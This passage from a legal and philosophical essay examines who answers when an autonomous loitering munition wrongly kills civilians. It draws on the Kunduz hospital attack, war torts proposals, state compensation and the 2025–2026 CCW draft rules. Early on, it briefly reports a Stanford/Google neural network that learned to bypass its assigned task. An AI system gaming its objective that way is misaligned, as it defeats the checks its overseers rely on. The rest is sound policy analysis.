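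McDougall replies with a hypothetical case. A weapon has passed its legal review, and extensive trials show that it can comply with the law of war. It then behaves in a way nobody predicted and unlawfully kills civilians before anyone can stop it. She thinks this could happen because no software test covers everything and the law does not demand a 100% success rate. She mentions a neural network that researchers at Stanford University and Google trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, which learned to bypass the task they had set.

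Her test case is persuasive and very close to the original bus case. Dunlap and McFarland's argument has a separate problem. It may identify someone who broke a rule, but a prosecutor would still have to prove the mental element of a war crime.

### Honest mistakes

Other writers accept that the gap exists but deny that it is new. Patrick Taylor Smith argues that human soldiers also do things their commanders neither ordered nor anticipated, and that nobody answers for many of the resulting deaths. Heller (2023) develops this into a defence of autonomous weapons. He argues that critics compare the weapons with an idealised human who sees accurately and reasons calmly, whereas real soldiers are frightened, tired and biased. He expects the weapons eventually to follow the law of war better than soldiers ever have.

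Heller compares a machine's error to a soldier mistaking a vehicle for an enemy tank and attacking it, or to a normally reliable missile malfunctioning and killing civilians. Neither case is a war crime if the soldier had no reason to suspect anything was wrong. According to Bo's reply, which quotes the argument, Heller thinks a responsibility gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing one. He expects it to be smaller because machines should misidentify fewer targets.

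Whether autonomous weapons make the responsibility gap smaller depends on how one measures it. In an invented example, human gunners wrongly destroy 100 civilian vehicles during a campaign, and investigators find somebody at fault in 10 cases. Autonomous munitions would have wrongly destroyed only 40, with somebody at fault in 2. The number of vehicles for which nobody answers would fall from 90 to 38, but their share of the total would rise from 90% to 95%. Heller's argument concerns the number, which surely matters more to anyone on the road. Sparrow would care more about the share, because he thinks that someone must accept responsibility for every death.

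Despite the lower error rate, even the number of wrongly destroyed vehicles that nobody answers for might not fall if armies used the munitions more often than they had used gunners. With three times as many attacks, the munitions would wrongly destroy 120 vehicles, and nobody would answer for 114 of them.

Bo objects to the comparison itself because most armies plan to use people and machines together, which often makes it impossible to say which of them made a mistake. Programmers choose what a system learns from, workers label its training data, and the system's output shapes what an officer sees and decides. She cites a targeting system that treats regularly changing one's phone number as one of several signs that a person is a combatant. If such a system marks the wrong person and an officer approves the strike after 20 seconds, the mistake belongs partly to whoever chose that sign,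 partly to the officer and partly to whoever gave him so little time.

Lawyers call it a "forced error" when a person makes the final mistake but earlier failures in the system made it inevitable. Bo warns that courts may blame that person anyway. She cites aviation research that found investigators of some accidents kept blaming the pilots as automated systems took over more of the flying. In such cases there is no gap in the sense that someone takes the blame, but that person may be the wrong one.

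Bo also rejects the idea that the existing gap is inevitable. Prosecutors rarely bring cases over unlawful attacks, partly because war crimes law focuses on intended harm and partly because governments lack the will to prosecute. Casualty estimators can say the commander pressed them for a low figure, and the commander can say he trusted it. Bo wants the law to adapt to mistakes that spread across a system. She expects cases to turn increasingly on failures of supervision and on whether developers and users could foresee the risk.

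Heller (2025) replies in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that an army should use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the state can show that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks the weapons may soon pass this test in the air and at sea, but perhaps not for decades, or ever, in close fighting in cities. He answers Bo's point that reliable figures on human error are lacking by citing psychological experiments and extensive statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. He adds that armies can train machines on far more situations than they can train soldiers on, and that they cannot realistically train a soldier to cope with the fear of death.

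This is a good answer to someone who would reject the weapons even if they killed fewer civilians, but a weaker answer to Bo on responsibility. Even if a state showed that its munitions make half as many mistakes as its gunners, investigators might still be unable to work out who was at fault for a particular mistake. Heller may be right that using the munitions would be better on balance, but that does not make it acceptable to leave investigators with nobody to question.

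Other writers would call the deaths an accident and deny that they leave a moral problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare weapons with bridges. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain conditions, and if it collapses in those conditions, somebody is at fault. But perhaps nobody is at fault if it collapses in a storm so rare that society had reasonably decided not to pay for protection against it. The comparison helps explain why the careful brigade commander might not deserve blame. However, people who use a bridge benefit from it and may have had some say in how safe it should be, whereas the bus passengers had no say in how many errors the munitions could make.

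### The hospital in Kunduz

An American attack in 2015 can be used to test Heller's claim that human mistakes already go unpunished. In the early hours of 3 October, an AC-130 gunship fired 211 shells in about half an hour at a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz, killing 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran the hospital. People chose the building and fired at it, and the gunship was not an autonomous weapon.

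The crew was looking for an Afghan intelligence building that the Taliban had reportedly seized, a few hundred metres from the hospital. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, explained in November 2015 how they came to attack the hospital instead. The crew had taken off early, without a normal briefing or the list of sites they must not strike. In flight, equipment failures stopped the aircraft from sending video or electronic messages. The crew then moved away because they thought someone had fired a missile at them, and from their new position the targeting system directed them to an open field.

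The crew looked for a nearby building that matched the description they had received by radio, and chose the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its original position, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept to the description. A minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. MSF had given those coordinates to American forces days earlier, and staff at Bagram had access to the no-strike list, but nobody noticed the match.

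In April 2016, US Central Command published its investigation. It found that some personnel had broken their rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It did not find a war crime, because nobody had known that the building was a hospital. General Joseph Votel, who headed the command, said that the term "war crime" was typically reserved for intentional acts. The military took administrative or disciplinary action against 16 service members, including a general, ranging from counselling and retraining to letters of reprimand and removal from command. None faced criminal charges. The United States also made condolence payments, including $6,000 for each death.

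The outcome at Kunduz supports Heller up to a point, because it suggests that a gap in criminal responsibility can arise without an autonomous weapon. Forty-two people died, the military found that its own personnel had broken the law, and nobody went on trial. A prosecutor at the International Criminal Court would also have struggled, since the crew's mistaken belief about the building would probably have ruled out intent.

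But the law did not have to treat these as honest mistakes and leave them unpunished. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch objected to Votel's explanation, pointing to war crimes convictions for reckless conduct. The Yugoslav tribunal, for example, accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians when it convicted Stanislav Galić. American military law also includes offences that do not require intent to harm civilians, such as dereliction of duty and negligent homicide. It is uncertain whether prosecutors could have proved any of these, but the military chose to deal with the case without a court martial. That choice fits Bo's explanation, that governments often lack the will to prosecute, at least as well as it fits Heller's.

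Kunduz also shows how hard it is to separate human errors from machine errors. The table lists the main failures, with an assessment of whether an autonomous munition could have avoided them.

| What went wrong | Was it a human or a technical failure? | Could it happen with an autonomous munition? |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft took off without the no-strike list | Human | Yes, if nobody loads the list into the munition |
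| The aircraft could not send video or electronic messages | Technical | Yes, and some munitions operate without a link by design |
| The targeting system pointed to an open field | Technical, after the crew changed position | Yes, if the munition's navigation or sensors are inaccurate |
| The crew kept to the description when the system later pointed to the right building | Human | Not in the same way, though a poor target profile could match the wrong building every time |
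| Headquarters did not notice that the coordinates were the hospital's | Human | Only if the munition reports its target and a person has time to check it |

Heller's best argument is that an autonomous munition with the no-strike list in its memory might never have attacked the hospital. If it had attacked anyway, there would have been fewer people to hold responsible, because the munition would have removed some opportunities for human error. There would have been no crew to discipline for ignoring the coordinates, and perhaps no headquarters staff to discipline for failing to check them. Investigators could still have asked who planned the mission and who loaded the list.

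Disciplinary action also worked better at Kunduz than criminal law did. MSF considered the penalties inadequate and called for an independent investigation. But because individuals had broken rules, the military could identify them and remove some from command without having to prove that anyone intended to attack a hospital. If everyone in the original bus case had followed the rules, investigators would have no similar reason to discipline anyone.

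### Accepting the blame in advance

Some philosophers want to close the moral gap by having people accept responsibility in advance. Oimann describes a proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens for "blank check" liability, under which a high-ranking person agrees beforehand to take responsibility for whatever a military robot does. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose a "moral gambit", in which the people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon know that it may act unpredictably and hope it will not, but agree to accept moral responsibility if it does.

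For Taddeo and Blanchard, the agreement to accept responsibility must be voluntary, so a rank or an order is not enough, and those who make it must understand the weapon and its risks. This answers one objection to blaming commanders for the unforeseeable, because a person who knowingly accepts a risk cannot later complain that responsibility was imposed on him. But voluntary agreement seems hard to obtain in an army, since a brigade commander whose division has ordered him to attack with the weapon can hardly refuse that responsibility without refusing the order.

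They also limit the proposal to non-lethal weapons. They think it is wrong to take the gambit with a lethal weapon, even for someone willing to accept the blame, because it risks other people's lives. A loitering munition that destroys vehicles with people inside them would presumably count as lethal. Their argument therefore does not close the gap in the bus case, and it supports Sparrow's conclusion that nobody should have launched the munition.

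Oimann groups both proposals with no-fault liability and other practical arrangements that decide who answers for harm whether or not anyone deserves blame. She thinks they cannot satisfy the desire for retribution. A volunteer who did everything properly is not the culprit the families want. He could apologise and resign, but a criminal court could not convict him just because he had agreed in advance to take the blame.

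Sven Nyholm bases responsibility on the relationship between people and the weapon. He compares a military robot to a child who gardens at a parent's suggestion and under the parent's supervision. The child may do most of the work, but the parent started it and can stop it. Similarly, he argues, the people who start and supervise an operation are responsible for what the robot does. The comparison suits a munition that someone can watch and recall better than one that has been flying out of radio contact for two hours, which is more like a child left alone with shears. The parent would certainly be to blame in that case, but for carelessly leaving the child alone, not just for being the parent. Oimann worries that commanders could be blamed simply for their place in the hierarchy.

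A few writers would hold the weapon itself responsible. Daniel Tigard suggests that people could in a sense punish an artificial agent by restricting its use or rewriting its code. Rewriting the code might well prevent another attack on a bus, but most people would consider that a repair rather than a punishment. Oimann rejects the idea that the weapon is responsible because its abilities still depend on the software and hardware that humans gave it. States have taken a similar view. According to McDougall, the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons agreed in 2018 that accountability cannot pass to machines.

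### Is the gap a reason to ban the weapons?

McDougall accepts that her test case leaves a gap in criminal law, but she does not think this gap should determine whether states ban autonomous weapons. She argues that international criminal law normally follows existing prohibitions elsewhere, and that states should not prohibit something merely because they cannot punish it. When she took part for Australia in negotiations on adding new war crimes to the Rome Statute, most delegations, including her own, wanted to know whether international law already clearly prohibited the conduct.

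Her second argument resembles Heller's. If states had to ban any conduct that might kill civilians unlawfully without leaving an individual to convict, they would have to ban human soldiers too. This is effective against an argument that relies only on the criminal gap, but less so against Sparrow, whose objection is moral. He could say that a soldier who makes an honest mistake can at least understand what he has done and answer for it, even if no court convicts him.

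Many supporters of a ban also argue that a gap would weaken the deterrence of unlawful attacks and deny victims the remedy to which they have a right. Thompson Chengeta, whom McDougall quotes, calls accountability "the crux of International Law". McDougall doubts some of these arguments but does not examine them in detail. The deterrence argument seems strongest for careless commanders, since punishment cannot deter a mistake that a commander could not have foreseen. For careless commanders, better enforcement or a new offence might work as well as a ban.

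Finally, McDougall argues that states can always amend criminal law to close the gap. In her view, they first have to decide whether they can tolerate the risk that a carefully tested weapon will kill civilians unlawfully and, if not, whom to make responsible. But she finds that most of the amendments scholars propose would not work in her test case, because they depend on somebody having been careless. To close the gap completely, states would therefore need an offence that required no fault, but this could make a scapegoat of a commander who had done nothing wrong, which Crootof considers unjust.

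## Who can be held responsible if no individual could have foreseen the harm?

A state may have to pay compensation, or an army may remove an officer from command, even if nobody foresaw the harm. Other forms of responsibility require only that a reasonable person would have foreseen it, whether or not the commander did. That standard covers careless commanders, but not the commander in the original bus case, because nobody could have predicted the fault.

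### Compensation from the state

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I (AP I) makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". A party that violates the Protocol or the Geneva Conventions must pay compensation "if the case demands" (ICRC, *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*). States outside AP I can also be held responsible, because the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907 has a similar rule and customary law also requires reparation.

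The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out the general rules, which lawyers widely regard as customary law. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) explains that a state is responsible if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

Attribution to the state is easy in the bus case. The brigade commander and the operator are both soldiers, so their acts count as the state's, even if they disobeyed orders or exceeded their authority. A state claiming compensation would not have to establish which of them did wrong, as a prosecutor would.

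It is harder to show that the state broke a rule. The duties to take constant care and to do everything feasible to verify a target depend on what was practicable at the time. If the brigade took every feasible precaution, it met those duties, and there is no breach to attribute to the state.

That leaves the principle of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether a state violates it when it attacks civilians through an honest and reasonable mistake. Some say it does, because the basic rule does not mention a state of mind, whereas the definition of the grave breach includes the word "wilfully". Others say that "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent.

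Pacholska favours the second view, though she finds only modest support for it. In 2005 a claims commission for the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia found considerable evidence that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but no evidence that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the High Court in London, ruling on arms exports to Saudi Arabia, described the principle as prohibiting "intentional attacks against civilians", though its decision may not have depended on that remark. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions. This is limited evidence for a rule that binds every state, but Pacholska found no clear practice supporting the opposite view.

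Pacholska tests her view on a hypothetical case. Villagers fleeing an attack approach a military base after dark, carrying machetes for protection, and ignore its warnings. An automated defence system identifies them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they confirm that the group is hostile, and he authorises fire. She concludes that the state has not broken the law if no other precaution was feasible, whether the mistake began with the sentries or the software. In the other version, a fully autonomous system fires without anyone checking. She finds a breach here because the commander did not do everything feasible to verify the target. His decision to use the system was wrongful and attributable to the state.

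The bus case falls between these two versions. As in the second, nobody confirmed the target, but the munition only looked for a type of target that people had defined. Pacholska reserves the term "fully autonomous" for weapons that could change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework, which do not exist. Whether the state is responsible probably depends on the radio link. If the operator had a clear video feed and time to look at it, checking the vehicle was feasible, and the state is responsible because he did not. If the enemy was jamming the link, the lawyers would have to argue about the checks before launch, and a careful brigade may have made all of them.

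A state might also call the strike a technical failure. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as *force majeure*, an event beyond the state's control that excuses it. A broken fin that sends a munition into a bus might qualify. A classifier's error is a less clear case, because nothing broke and the classifier applied what it had learned to an image unlike those in its training. Pacholska warns against treating every failure of military AI as a technical error. An overlooked design fault could make the state responsible for an inadequate weapons review, but not if the reviewers did their work properly and could not have detected the fault.

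### The weapon as an agent of the state

Pacholska thinks it may be unfair to make the state's responsibility depend on a commander's wrongdoing. A commander might use a complex weapon that has passed its legal review, in conditions like those of its tests, and still face military justice if the weapon fails. For fully autonomous weapons, she suggests attributing their conduct directly to the state by treating them as its agents.

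Pacholska takes the idea from an advisory opinion on the United Nations, in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) defined an agent as "any person through whom it acts". The judges had humans in mind, but she sees nothing in the definition that would prevent extending it to objects. She presents this as a proposal, not as current law. It would not give the weapon rights or make it accountable. International law has special rules on some objects, such as satellites that cause damage, but no general rule on a state's responsibility for its objects.

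The proposal would spare the commander, but it deals with attribution, which was already easy to establish. The claimant state would still need to prove a breach. If an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the principle of distinction, someone has to decide whether a machine can make such a mistake. A munition holds no beliefs, so it cannot be honestly mistaken, but it also cannot intend to attack civilians. The proposal would help the bus passengers' families only if a court also held that distinction is an objective rule, and in that case the commander's launch would already be enough to establish a breach.

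### Who can claim, and where

Even if the state has broken the law, the families may receive nothing. According to the ICRC's online casebook, most writers and court decisions hold that the responsible state owes compensation to the injured state, not to individual victims. *The Case for War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) adds that states regularly give up their nationals' claims in peace treaties and need not pass on any money they do receive.

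If the bus was carrying the enemy state's citizens, that state could claim for them. If the brigade was defending its own country, the passengers may have been that country's citizens, and no foreign state would normally claim on their behalf. They would have to rely on their own country's law or on human rights law, which increasingly requires states to compensate victims directly.

Families usually cannot sue in a foreign court because of state immunity, the rule that one state's courts may not try another state for its official acts. In 2012 the ICJ held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes, and that the seriousness of the crimes did not remove the immunity. The responsible state still owes compensation, but immunity leaves families without a court that can order it to pay. The ICJ hears disputes only between states that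 have accepted its jurisdiction. When *War Torts* appeared in 2016, 72 of the UN's 193 members had accepted that jurisdiction as generally compulsory, and China, France, Russia and the United States had not.

The families of the people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 received more compensation than most victims' families do. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *War Torts*, the ship's Aegis combat system had mislabelled the plane as a fighter, and the crew authorised the shot although hard data suggested that it was no threat. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting fault. That was more than $200,000 for each person killed, whereas the United States paid $6,000 per death after the Kunduz hospital attack. The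 families had a government willing to pursue the case for years, and the case ended without a finding on who was to blame.

### War torts

In *War Torts*, Crootof argues that states should be strictly liable for the actions of the autonomous weapons they field, meaning they would have to pay without proof of fault. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes damages, and she calls the wartime equivalent a "war tort". The state would have a defence only if it proved that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

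One practical reason she gives is that so many people are involved in designing, making and using the weapon that it would be nearly impossible to prove that one person's carelessness caused the harm. She also compares using autonomous weapons to other lawful activities that no amount of care makes safe. Many legal systems already apply strict liability to such activities, partly because it affects how often people engage in them as well as how carefully.

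Suppose, for illustration, that each launch has a 1% chance of wrongly destroying a civilian vehicle, and that compensation averages $2 million. Under strict liability, the expected cost is $20,000 per launch. An army planning 100 launches should expect to pay $2 million, and could cut that to $200,000 by making only 10. Under a negligence rule, an army that took reasonable care would owe nothing, however many munitions it launched.

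But the 2016 proposal might not have covered the deaths on the bus. It defined war torts as serious violations of the law of war, so if an honest mistake is not a violation, it may not be a war tort either. In 2022, Crootof published a second article called *War Torts*, which proposes that states pay for both lawful and unlawful acts that harm civilians in armed conflict. The families would then only need to show that the munition killed the passengers, not that anyone had broken a rule.

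The wider version also avoids a bad incentive. In the invented campaign described earlier, the munitions wrongly destroyed fewer civilian vehicles than human gunners did. If the state had to pay only for the munitions' mistakes, it would save money by using the gunners, who would kill more civilians.

The institution could be a tribunal, a claims commission or a combination. Crootof points to the fund for victims of the September 11 attacks as a possible model. Families could choose between a fairly quick, almost guaranteed payment and a lawsuit that might establish what had happened. In her earlier article, she suggested independent representatives who could sue on behalf of people whose governments would not. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) also considers domestic courts, victims' funds and the defences that states might raise.

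In *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026) propose a simpler scheme in which a state would compensate any civilian harmed by its military operations. They model it on an American programme from the Second World War that still covers civilian contractors injured by the hazards of war. A state could create the scheme by domestic law, without a treaty, so it is more likely to happen soon, but the state could also abolish it if the payments became expensive.

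Ronen warns in *Avoid or compensate?* that something close to strict liability would probably upset the balance of interests in the law of war. For instance, a defender could park tanks beside a bus route, and the attacker would have to compensate any passengers it harmed. The legal defence in Crootof (2016) would not help the attacker, because the passengers themselves had done nothing unreasonable. Abraham (2023) objects in *Frameworks for Accountability* that relying heavily on private law would compensate too many people, though relying on it too little would leave out some whom armies had wronged.

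Crootof predicts that without a system of tort liability, public anger over an accident would push courts to stretch criminal law. The Kunduz attack is a reason to doubt this, because it led to no criminal trial.

### Discipline and negligent killing

Article 86(2) of AP I allows for disciplinary as well as criminal responsibility, but it does not define the disciplinary offences, so they depend on each state's military law.

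Under the American military code, a service member commits dereliction of duty if he knew or should have known of a duty and, deliberately or through neglect, failed to perform it. A prosecutor does not have to prove that he foresaw any harm. Suppose brigade orders required the commander to read the trial report before every launch, and he did not. He could be guilty of dereliction even if the report contained nothing about the fault that led to the bus passengers' deaths. But the court would be punishing him for not reading the report, not for the deaths.

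For the deaths themselves, a prosecutor could consider manslaughter through culpable negligence, which requires a serious disregard of foreseeable danger, or the lesser offence of negligent homicide. *War Torts* quotes the American manual for courts martial, under which negligent homicide requires showing less care for others' safety than "a reasonably careful person would have exercised". In 1979 a military appeals court justified punishing simple negligence this way by pointing to the great danger of careless acts in the armed forces.

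The prosecutor would also have to prove that the killing was unlawful and that the carelessness caused it. The commander who sent untested munitions over a busy road in a downpour might be convicted if rain caused the error. If the error had a cause unrelated to the rain, the charge over the deaths could fail, though a dereliction charge might remain. The careful commander should be acquitted, since a reasonable officer in his position would also have launched the munitions.

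In 1921 a German court in Leipzig convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence after he passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill all enemy wounded. A court today would probably treat this as an intentional crime, so the case is a weak precedent for judging officers who trust a machine.

Armies can also impose sanctions without a trial. Dickinson (2018) argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that writers have overlooked this administrative accountability. The law professor James Kraska proposes a broader concept of "command accountability", which Spadaro notes includes administrative and non-judicial measures as well as criminal responsibility. In Kraska's view, commanders are always accountable to their military and civilian superiors for the weapons they use, so autonomous weapons create no gap in accountability.

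A general could relieve the brigade commander of command the morning after the strike solely because he had lost confidence in him, without proof that the commander foresaw the harm. This may be sensible while investigators find out what happened. But it makes the commander answerable to the general, not to the families, and the general may have ordered him to use the munitions. If the investigation clears the commander and he still loses his career, the army will have blamed him without establishing that anyone was at fault.

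### Changing command responsibility

Other writers would amend the criminal doctrine itself, under which a weapon is probably not a subordinate at present. According to Spadaro, Peter Margulies and Neha Jain have proposed new versions of command responsibility that could accommodate some form of wrongdoing by machines. Margulies wants commanders to exercise "dynamic diligence", with specially trained staff who keep reassessing a weapon and adjusting the limits on its use.

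*War Torts* describes a possible amended rule under which a person could be liable if she had effective control over an autonomous weapon, knew or had reason to know of its propensity to violate the law of war, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent such violations. No human subordinate would need to be guilty. The commander whom the manufacturer had warned about buses could then be convicted even though his operator was innocent. The commander in the original case could not be convicted, because he had no reason to know of any such propensity.

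Jenks and Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, argue that commanders cannot monitor AI-enabled systems closely enough to meet the should-have-known test. They would change the knowledge requirement to ask whether the commander acted reasonably. Armies would have to train officers in when, where and at what risk they may use such systems. Without that training, an officer's peers would have no basis for judging what was reasonable.

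Their criticism of the existing test is not entirely convincing. The test already protects a commander who could not have known, so he does not fail it just because he could not monitor the weapon. But they are right that "reasonable" means little when few officers have used the weapon. If the brigade commander was the first to fly these munitions over a wet road, a court could not easily judge what an experienced commander would have done.

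Jenks and Roff also propose "acquisition accountability", which would move some criminal liability to the officials who review and approve weapons. If a later violation was objectively foreseeable, these officials would be liable instead of the commander. Geoffrey Corn has proposed a similar idea, "procurement responsibility". Shifting liability to the officials makes sense when they had two years to test the weapon in a laboratory and the commander had only an afternoon with a manual. But if the officials told the commander not to use the weapon in rain and he did anyway, their own mistake is not a good reason to excuse him.

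Crootof's objection to criminalising negligence applies to all these proposals. In *War Torts* she predicts that prosecutors would either choose cases for political reasons or bring none, which would damage respect for international criminal law. A reviewer who misses a foreseeable defect is at fault, though less so than someone who kills deliberately, so other critics are unfair to Jenks and Roff when they say that the proposals punish people without fault. That criticism would be fair if a version dropped foreseeability to cover the original bus case.

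### What investigators would need

Most of these claims and charges depend on records that the army or the manufacturer holds. According to Bo and colleagues, investigators may be unable to explain a classifier's decision, but digital logs and audits could help them trace a particular choice to the person who made it. Bo and colleagues recommend that states share information about how they investigate harmful incidents and identify technical features that would make responsibility easier or harder to trace.

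Attacks by loitering munitions are particularly hard to investigate because the munitions usually explode when they attack, destroying any log on board. Unless the munition sent its data back during the flight, investigators would have to work from copies of its software on the ground and from unused munitions of the same batch. They would need the exact software version, since an update installed soon after the attack could remove the fault before anyone had reproduced it. If the weapon learned during its flight, even a copy from before the launch might behave differently.

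The table lists the records that would matter most in the bus case.

| Record | What it could establish | Where it would matter most |
|---|---|---|
| The software version and target profile used that day | Whether the fault can be reproduced, and whether testers should have found it | Negligence by reviewers or developers |
| Sensor images and the classifier's output | Why the munition selected the bus | Whether the strike was a malfunction or a mistake |
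| The operator's screen, with times | Whether he could have seen the bus and stopped the attack | State responsibility and charges against the operator |
| Trial reports, and a list of who received them | Who had a warning | Command responsibility and dereliction |
| Orders, traffic surveys and weather forecasts | Which precautions were feasible | State responsibility and negligent killing |
| Wreckage and the names of the passengers | Which weapon hit the bus, and whom it killed | No-fault compensation |

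A no-fault scheme could pay the families using little more than the last row. One of its main advantages is that they could receive money while engineers were still arguing about the classifier. But a state that can settle the claim so easily has less reason to find out why the munition failed. Crootof hopes that central reporting of claims would help armies learn from their mistakes, but for that the payment records would also need to include the technical findings.

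An outside body could ask for the other records. Article 90 of AP I provides for an International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, and more than 70 states have accepted its competence in advance. It may investigate a dispute between two states if both have accepted its competence, in advance or for that case, and it publishes its findings only with their consent. According to the ICRC, states have never asked it to conduct an enquiry, although it offered its services after the Kunduz attack. It has completed one enquiry, outside its treaty role, into the death of a paramedic on a monitoring mission in Ukraine in 2017, at the request of the organisation running the mission.

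## Are states making foreseeability a condition of use?

Compensation, discipline and prosecution all come after the strike, but states could act earlier by forbidding commanders to use a weapon whose effects they cannot foresee. A commander who used one anyway would break the rule at launch, whatever the weapon hit. In 2021 the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The expert group that meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has included a similar ban in its drafts, but nothing it has written so far binds any state.

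### The ban in the December 2025 draft

The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, chair of the group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), collected the group's draft rules in a "rolling text" that he kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit using these weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law (IHL) requires in the circumstances.

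Much of this is already law for the parties to Additional Protocol I (AP I), because Article 51(4) prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit. The draft adds the word "anticipated", which may change less than it seems to, because an effect that nobody expects is hard to limit.

A second provision is weaker because it uses only the word "should". States should ensure that the people responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The draft also states that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". This rules out blaming the munition for the bus, but still allows a finding that no human was to blame.

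### How a ban would put information in the commander's hands

A state cannot know whether anyone can anticipate a weapon's effects unless somebody tests it. Under the December draft, states should test autonomous weapons, including in realistic simulations, and give guidance, training and instructions to operators and everyone in the responsible chain of command. States must also have effective internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of IHL.

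Suppose engineers find that the loitering munitions often misidentify buses as troop carriers on wet roads. The manual then tells crews not to fly them over wet roads with civilian traffic, and an instructor repeats this to every brigade commander who will use them. A commander who does so anyway can no longer claim that he wasn't warned. He has the information that Article 86(2) requires, even though the article's wording hasn't changed.

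This would matter most for a commander who never asks for test results, and who probably escapes the information test at present. If his state had to send him the results, he would receive them without asking, and the information test would come closer to "should have known". Training would be better evidence than a report on file, because an attendance list comes closer to proving the actual awareness that the trial judges in Naser Orić's case required.

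Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, said in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that users' "functional understanding" of a weapon is a key component of meaningful human control. A commander with this understanding knows the conditions in which the munition misidentifies vehicles, but need not know how its classifier works.

Testing can also protect a commander. If the engineers tested the munition in rain and found nothing wrong, their report gives him good reason to trust the munition, and a prosecutor will struggle to show that he should have concluded otherwise. This would have happened in the original bus case, where the testers had not predicted the fault.

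A duty to pass on test results could tempt an army to skip tests it expects to go badly. The ban would counteract this, because an army that had never flown the munition in rain could hardly claim that its commanders can anticipate what the munition will do in rain.

### How much would he have to foresee?

Delegates argued over the word "anticipated" during the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore wanted to keep the word because the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction". Canada suggested "reasonably anticipated". Singapore also opposed a proposal that humans must be able to give effect to their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. It argued that incoming threats in air defence may leave only seconds, too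 little time for a person to intervene meaningfully.

The ICRC similarly told the meeting that IHL requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. On this view, closing a road can count as control even if nobody can steer the munition.

The ban is best read as requiring a commander to be able to estimate roughly what kinds of mistake the weapon makes, and how often, in the conditions he expects. It cannot require him to predict each target, because the December draft provides for weapons carrying out a limited number of engagements autonomously.

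On that reading, a commander breaks the rule by sending untested munitions over a busy road in a downpour, but not if the munitions have passed thorough tests. But before launch, nobody can tell a munition with an unimagined fault from one without it, so a commander cannot obey a ban on unforeseeable effects by refusing to launch the faulty one. The ban therefore covers only weapons that somebody could have recognised as unpredictable, and does not resolve the original bus case.

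A requirement in the July 2026 draft of the group's report could have covered more weapons. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft required the weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Explainability is the hardest of these for a learned classifier to achieve. A munition might recognise tanks correctly in 999 trials out of 1,000 and still fail the requirement if nobody could explain how it did so. If states read the word strictly, this could exclude many weapons that rely on machine learning, including some that make fewer mistakes than human gunners.

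The ICRC also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. To illustrate the danger, it describes a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The limit would help in that case, because an army could not include buses in the target profile. It would not have saved the passengers in the original bus case, where the target profile already covered only armour.

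### What survived in September

The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) confirmed that the group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of Friday 4 September. When in den Bosch presented the report a week later, he listed a characterisation of the weapons, prohibitions, a requirement of control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility. He said that the risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting where he presented the report, also records what states thought was missing.

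The table compares the December draft with what states said about the text during and after the September session.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | What happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that nobody can anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | The ban was still in the July draft and probably survived in some form |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | The chair deleted the paragraph |
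| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly |
| Number of engagements | One of the suggested limits | Missing from a draft that week; the ICRC and several states asked for it back |
| Weapons that change their own mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | France listed this limit as absent |
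| Legal reviews | For new weapons and for significant modifications | Reviews were in the text hours before adoption, but France listed reviews of modified systems as absent |
| Accountability | Cannot pass to machines; states must ensure individual accountability | Measures on accountability remained, but France found their practical implementation missing |

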